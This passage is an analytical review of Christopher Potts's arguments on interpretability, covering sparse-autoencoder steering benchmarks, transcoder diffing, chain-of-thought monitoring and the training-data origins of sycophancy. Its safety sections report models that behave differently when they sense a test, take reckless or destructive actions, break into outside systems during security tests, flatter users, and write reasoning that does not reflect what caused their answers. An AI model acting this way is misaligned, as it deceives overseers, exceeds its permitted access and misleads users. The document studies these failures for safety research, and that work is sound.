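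Their selection method needs no labelled examples. They work out which words a unit's decoder direction should promote, then amplify the unit while the model reads "In my experience," and check whether one of those words becomes likely. After they discarded units that failed this check, SAE steering scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two tested layers of the 9-billion-parameter model, up from the 0.191 and 0.140 reported in AxBench. ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630 and 0.401, and prompting about 1.07 at both layers.

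Better selection accounts for only part of this gain. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without discarding anything, they got 0.293 and 0.387. The rerun alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement at the later layer. They suggest it scored higher because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. Either explanation is a reason to be careful about small gaps on AxBench, such as the one between SAEs and difference-in-means. The competing methods also had to steer towards all 500 concepts, whereas discarding units removes their concepts from the average, so the score leaves out concepts for which the method offers a user no help.

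Two papers from 2026 also explore better ways to choose units. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the units whose activity best tracks a behavior are often not the best ones for steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the geometry of the decoder directions can be used to partly predict how hard a unit is to steer without running the model. The signal was modest and weakened in later layers.

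Jørgensen and Hansen took the labels from people instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each SAE unit to the tag that best fit the posts in which it was often active, then kept the 50 best matches that passed a few filters, including a loose version of Arad and colleagues' check. On several forums, steering with these units came close to AxBench's LoRA score for the same model. It remained well below prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines".

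The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. The tags may be easier, since prompting also did better on them than on the old labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. But the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept.

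These results answer one of Potts's charges. Some SAE directions steer well, and AxBench's low average was partly due to poor labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged. But success that depends on human labels supports his larger point. SAEs were attractive because they needed no labels, and anyone with a set of tagged posts could compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1 directly. To show that the SAE adds something, Jørgensen and Hansen would need to run those methods on the same tags. Their selection also starts from the units and keeps whichever tags fit best, so it finds concepts that an SAE can steer towards. The task in AxBench was harder because the concept was chosen beforehand. Arad and colleagues' method is a better answer to Potts because it avoids labels, but it has the same limitation.

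### Is steering the right test?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions. Prompting is the right baseline for someone who wants to control a model, though it is less relevant to whether an SAE has found the model's own concepts. But that training doesn't explain why SAEs also lost to ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, which change activations as SAEs do.

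A stronger objection is that steering isn't the same as understanding. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering *controlled* damage, more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product. A low steering score can also mislead, as with Arad and colleagues' early-layer units. Such a unit may correctly mark something in the input that later layers use in complicated ways, but pushing it will not produce fluent text on that topic. Finding out whether the model uses the unit would require a more specific causal test, such as an interchange intervention.

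The most important defense of SAEs is that AxBench tests them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that other methods are often better when the researcher already knows the concept. They argue that SAEs are useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as which themes in a headline predict clicks. A researcher can't write a prompt or collect labelled examples for a theme nobody has thought of. An SAE supplies a long list of candidates, such as protests or direct requests, and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks.

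Potts considers the claim of free-form discovery misleading, for the reasons he gives about fixed dictionaries and hidden supervision. Those reasons matter less for this use than he implies, because a social scientist needs one good hypothesis, not a complete or unique list, and can test it on new headlines without the SAE. They matter much more to someone who searches an SAE for signs of deception, finds none and concludes that the model is safe. Another SAE trained on the same data might have contained the missing feature.

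### A sparse method from Potts's group

After Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its SAE research in 2025, Potts thought the reaction had gone too far. He compared the reaction to giving up carpentry because jigsaws turn out to be good only for cutting curves. He does not object to sparse tools in general, and he co-wrote a 2026 paper that introduces one.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, wanted to know what changes inside a model when it learns to reason at length. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its larger model R1. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a component's computation, where an SAE rebuilds a single activation. Here it imitates only the difference between the two models:

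MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

MLP is the part of each layer that processes each word's activation separately, and *T* is the transcoder. Because *T* only has to represent what training changed, it can be very sparse. It averaged 0.1 to 10 active features per word in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders.

The researchers checked faithfulness before interpreting anything. They built a hybrid by replacing the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's. Its top prediction for the next word differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. Adding the transcoders cut this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, and typically restored 50–90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added on four benchmarks.

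They then studied why reasoning models so often write "Wait". They traced this to 5,623 features, 2.4% of the total. Most of these directly promote words such as "wait" or "hmm", and the rest are active on fixed formatting in the prompt. Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and cut response length by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of hard competition problems.

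As Hu and colleagues admit, removing features chosen because they promote "wait" was almost bound to make the word less frequent. Adding features to the hybrid was a better test. The formatting features alone raised its rate of "wait" by 0.2 and the word-promoting features alone by 1.5, but together they raised it by 8.2, so the two groups reinforce each other. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy.

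Some of Potts's objections still apply. The paper uses a language model to sort features into types, and estimates from this that only about 8% relate directly to reasoning. A second training run might also divide the work among different features. The evidence about hesitation depends less on the language model's sorting, because the researchers picked those features by fixed rules and tested them by changing what the model did.

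## What Potts expects for better models and for safety

In his August 2025 essay, Potts argues that interpretability has already helped engineers build better models, but he can't name a case where it made a model safer.

### Replies to the skeptics

Potts argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than organisms, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He is replying to some skeptics who think any network good enough to be useful will be too complicated to explain, and he points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding organisms.

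This comparison is only half right, because people design the architecture and the training procedure but not the weights. Amodei repeats Olah's remark in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Access to every number in a network doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists, and Potts doesn't claim to have shown that one does. He takes the objection as a reason to look for better approaches.

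Other skeptics say that AI is engineering, and that trying things out takes fewer resources than stopping to develop theories. Potts answers that this is like saying structural engineers don't need models of wind shear. He accepts doubts about any particular new theory, but thinks that even people who prefer to wait should hope that someone else is working on theory.

A related objection comes from Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that simple methods given more computation eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. Potts denies that interpretability has to produce systems built around human knowledge. His example is positional encoding, which a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) uses to represent where each word is in a text. Researchers studied why the early schemes, which gave each position a fixed code, had trouble with long texts. They then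 found schemes that scaled better, without building in any knowledge about language.

### Has interpretability improved models?

Potts says he could make a very long list of improvements. In three of his examples, analysis leads to improvement in quite different ways.

- In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus displayed the image patterns that activated each part of a leading image classifier. They saw that its first layer covered some kinds of pattern poorly, changed the size and spacing of its filters, and got a better classifier.
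- Researchers noticed that large vision Transformers produced abnormally large activations at a few uninformative patches of background, apparently because the models used those places for other computations. Adding a few blank "register" tokens for this purpose removed the problem.
- Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The designers of H3, a state space model (an alternative to the Transformer), turned this ability into a small test. Existing state space models did badly on it, so they designed a layer that did well.

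In the first two cases, people looked inside a network, found a fault and fixed it. In the third, a discovery about Transformers provided a behavioral test for a different architecture. All three support Potts's claim, although none depended on the strict causal tests he asks for elsewhere. He also says causal abstraction improved steering. It did compared with other ways of editing activations, but prompting still did better in most of the AxBench comparisons.

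Potts then makes a much broader claim, that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He includes ad hoc studies that rely on intuition and trial and error, which he calls "still interpretability work". Under a definition this wide, interpretability is almost certain to be useful. A skeptic can accept everything Potts says about positional encodings and still doubt the value of circuits or sparse autoencoders.

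His call for "a clear path from analysis to improvement" is more demanding. Zeiler and Fergus meet it because the fault they saw suggested what to change. A correct diagram of how a model adds two numbers might not suggest any change. He admits that this preference could narrow the field, and his four recommendations partly guard against that. He wants deeper theory, rich analyses of phenomena that people care about, more concrete improvements to models, and a field that diversifies away from AI safety. He says he wants to meet less skepticism and recruit more of his smartest colleagues. Diversifying would also make the field's reputation depend less on the area where he thinks it has delivered least.

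### GPT-4o and behavioral testing

Potts says that gains in safety have come mostly from behavioral evaluations, adjustments to training and good system design. His main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

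OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use showed that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

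As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit or activation, or got a warning from analyzing the model's internals. "I still don't have a success story to point to here", Potts concludes. If advanced interpretability had played a meaningful role, he would have been convinced that interpretability and safety belonged together.

The case supports behavioral testing less than his summary suggests. Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. Behavioral evidence revealed the problem only after the public release. OpenAI's immediate remedies were to revise the system prompt and restore the old version, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed better training and system prompts among the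 next steps.

Potts also changes what he counts as interpretability between the two parts of the essay. He includes informal analysis when he argues that interpretability improves models. But he says that "free-form analysis" found the causes of GPT-4o's sycophancy, and does not count this as a success for interpretability. Under a consistent standard, either interpretability helped with GPT-4o or his list of improvements is shorter. Some of the contrast he draws between better models and safer ones therefore comes from how he defines interpretability.

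Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular deployment, he would have large, diverse teams of people and AIs look for weaknesses, and would rely on them for his main risk assessments in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, both to support this testing and to prepare for when it begins to fail, which he thinks is inevitable as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

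Amodei worries about the same failure but considers it more urgent. He argues that if a model might be deceiving people, its outward behavior is unreliable evidence, much as you can't identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would be very likely to detect many kinds of problem. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would reach that point within 5–10 years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

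Amodei had limited evidence for his ambitious forecast. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei wrote that there was still a gap between theory and practical value. His forecast is not directly comparable with Potts's remark that reverse engineering a large model might take 40 or 400 years, because a scan could be useful long before anyone understood the whole model.

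### Interpretability in Anthropic's safety assessments

Since the essay, Anthropic has made interpretability a regular part of its system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from later in 2025, has about 25 pages on the model's internals. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that researchers gave the model emails designed to trick it into blackmail and found that features for artificial or test-like situations became active. When they suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

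This is close to the success Potts was looking for. Because the researchers intervened, they had evidence that the model's internal recognition of a test affected its behavior, so they had reason to discount some good test results. But the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so the finding did not expose a badly misaligned model.

The 2026 cards contain similar findings. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment active during forbidden actions, even when the written reasoning showed no sign of them. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicated the model represented these actions as transgressive at the time.

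An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that this awareness shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that the model's card gives little or no estimate of how much behavior changed, or in which direction. Potts's demand for causal tests applies here too, because a judge's opinion that an internal state influenced a choice is weaker evidence than changing that state and observing the result.

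Interpretability now helps Anthropic interpret what its models do, but the evidence that changed its overall risk estimate came from the models' behavior, as Potts would have predicted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that the search had missed. They then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these incidents.

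### Can people rely on a model's written reasoning?

A monitor can also read a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a valuable but fragile opportunity. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. If a harmful act requires long planning, some of the plan should appear there. The text also often reveals a model's intentions when the task doesn't require writing them down, though this is less dependable.

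In July 2026, after a workshop on the subject, Potts argued that such monitoring is useful now but can't be the long-term answer.

1. Developers train models to write out their reasoning because it improves results. People's ability to follow the text is a lucky side effect, and developers will probably sacrifice it if it gets in the way of performance.
2. The text need not reflect what caused the answer. A model may have settled on the answer before writing anything, or the text may leave out what mattered.
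3. Not all computation can be put into words. A model already does a great deal of computation when it processes the prompt, and does more each time it produces another word.
4. A monitor that reads only text will therefore miss something, so monitoring must eventually read internal states as well.

Potts admits this is a convenient conclusion for an interpretability researcher. He also has little confidence that the existing tools are good enough. Some people at the workshop wanted to ban architectures that can compute at length without producing text, but he would rather develop better ways to monitor what happens inside them.

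Korbak and colleagues accept the second and third premises but reply that a monitor can be valuable even if it doesn't catch everything. The disagreement is mainly about how long the most dangerous behavior will keep needing readable reasoning, and they concede that some harmful acts may need little of it. Potts's argument shows that text is incomplete, but not that reading internal states will work better. A sparse autoencoder can miss a feature that another one finds, so a monitor built on it would also have gaps.

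Potts's group has tested the second premise. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied what happens when training rewards only the final answer. They cut a model's reasoning off after *k* tokens, made it answer at once, and recorded the probability *p_k* that it gave to its original answer. They then compared this with *p_T*, the probability after all *T* tokens:

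CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the model assigns its answer a 90% probability before it reasons and that probability stays at 90% throughout, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is 0.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the text is clear enough for someone else to check. Another model reads the reasoning, with the answer deleted, and tries to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Yu and colleagues call this permissive, because reasoning can pass even if it leaves out necessary steps.

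They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

They also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did about as well this way, with accuracy on average 5 points higher than with reasoning. On the other tasks, it did 18 points better with reasoning. This supports Potts's warning but also fits the distinction Korbak and colleagues draw, since the text mattered least where the model could manage without it. These results come from small models solving puzzles, so they can't settle what happens when a much stronger model plans something dangerous.

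The problem was at least partly fixable. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on worked reasoning from a stronger one. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency reached about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also helped, without reducing accuracy. However, Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on the reasoning can make it a less faithful record, so a higher score after such training is weaker evidence than the same score without it.

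### Tracing sycophancy to training data

In his September 2026 talk, Potts looks for the origins of a model's behavior in its training examples. He is interested in subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a behavior from examples that seem unrelated to it. One method he presents generates training examples to produce a chosen effect, even a QR code pattern in the model's weights, so researchers can study cases where they know what the data caused. His case study from ordinary training is sycophancy in OLMo, a model whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions.

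In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often models switched to a wrong answer after a simulated user objected to their correct one. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and the user objected in one of 11 ways. OLMo 3 7B switched 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

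In preference training, a model sees pairs of responses and learns to favor the "chosen" one over the "rejected" one. For about half of OLMo's pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. In theory, such training rewards a response *y* according to ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), which measures how much likelier the chosen model is to write it than the rejected model. Blank and colleagues therefore expected the trained model's sycophancy to follow

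ln(s_C/s_R)

where *s_C* and *s_R* are the two models' sycophancy rates. This is about 3.1 for the Qwen pair and −3.1 if the labels are reversed. Training on these pairs alone produced 35% sycophancy, and reversing the labels brought it down to 0.6%. Over 15 pairs of models, the formula explained about three quarters of the variation.

The examples looked harmless. Only 11, or 0.004% of the dataset, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace sycophancy to bias in people's preferences, which can teach a model that agreement is good. Blank and colleagues found no such pattern in OLMo's data, where the chosen responses agreed with the user 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one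 in 10.6% of cases. This counts against the bias explanation for OLMo but not for GPT-4o, where OpenAI suspected users' ratings were a cause.

Blank and colleagues also used the model's activations to look for the responsible examples. They computed how activations had changed during preference training, then removed the examples in which the difference between the chosen and rejected responses was most similar to that change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples this way had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%. Here, removing as many as 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. The signal was spread so widely that a random 75,000 examples from the Qwen pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

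The advice is to take chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, or to let a judge select them from a large pool of models. A second model, Tülu 3, gave similar results. Its original preference data, which a judge had selected, slightly reduced sycophancy, but responses from the Qwen pair more than doubled it. The experiments covered only models with 7–8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. Developers would also need to check whether the remedy makes training less effective, because the training is meant to use the difference in quality between the two Qwen models.

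This is much of what Potts found missing in 2025. His group took a problem that people care about, identified the training stage and the choice of data behind it, and showed how to make it better or worse. The work counts as a success for interpretability only under his broader definition, because the decisive evidence came from retraining models and testing their behavior. The team didn't explain how OLMo computes a sycophantic answer, and their method that used its activations failed to find examples worth removing.
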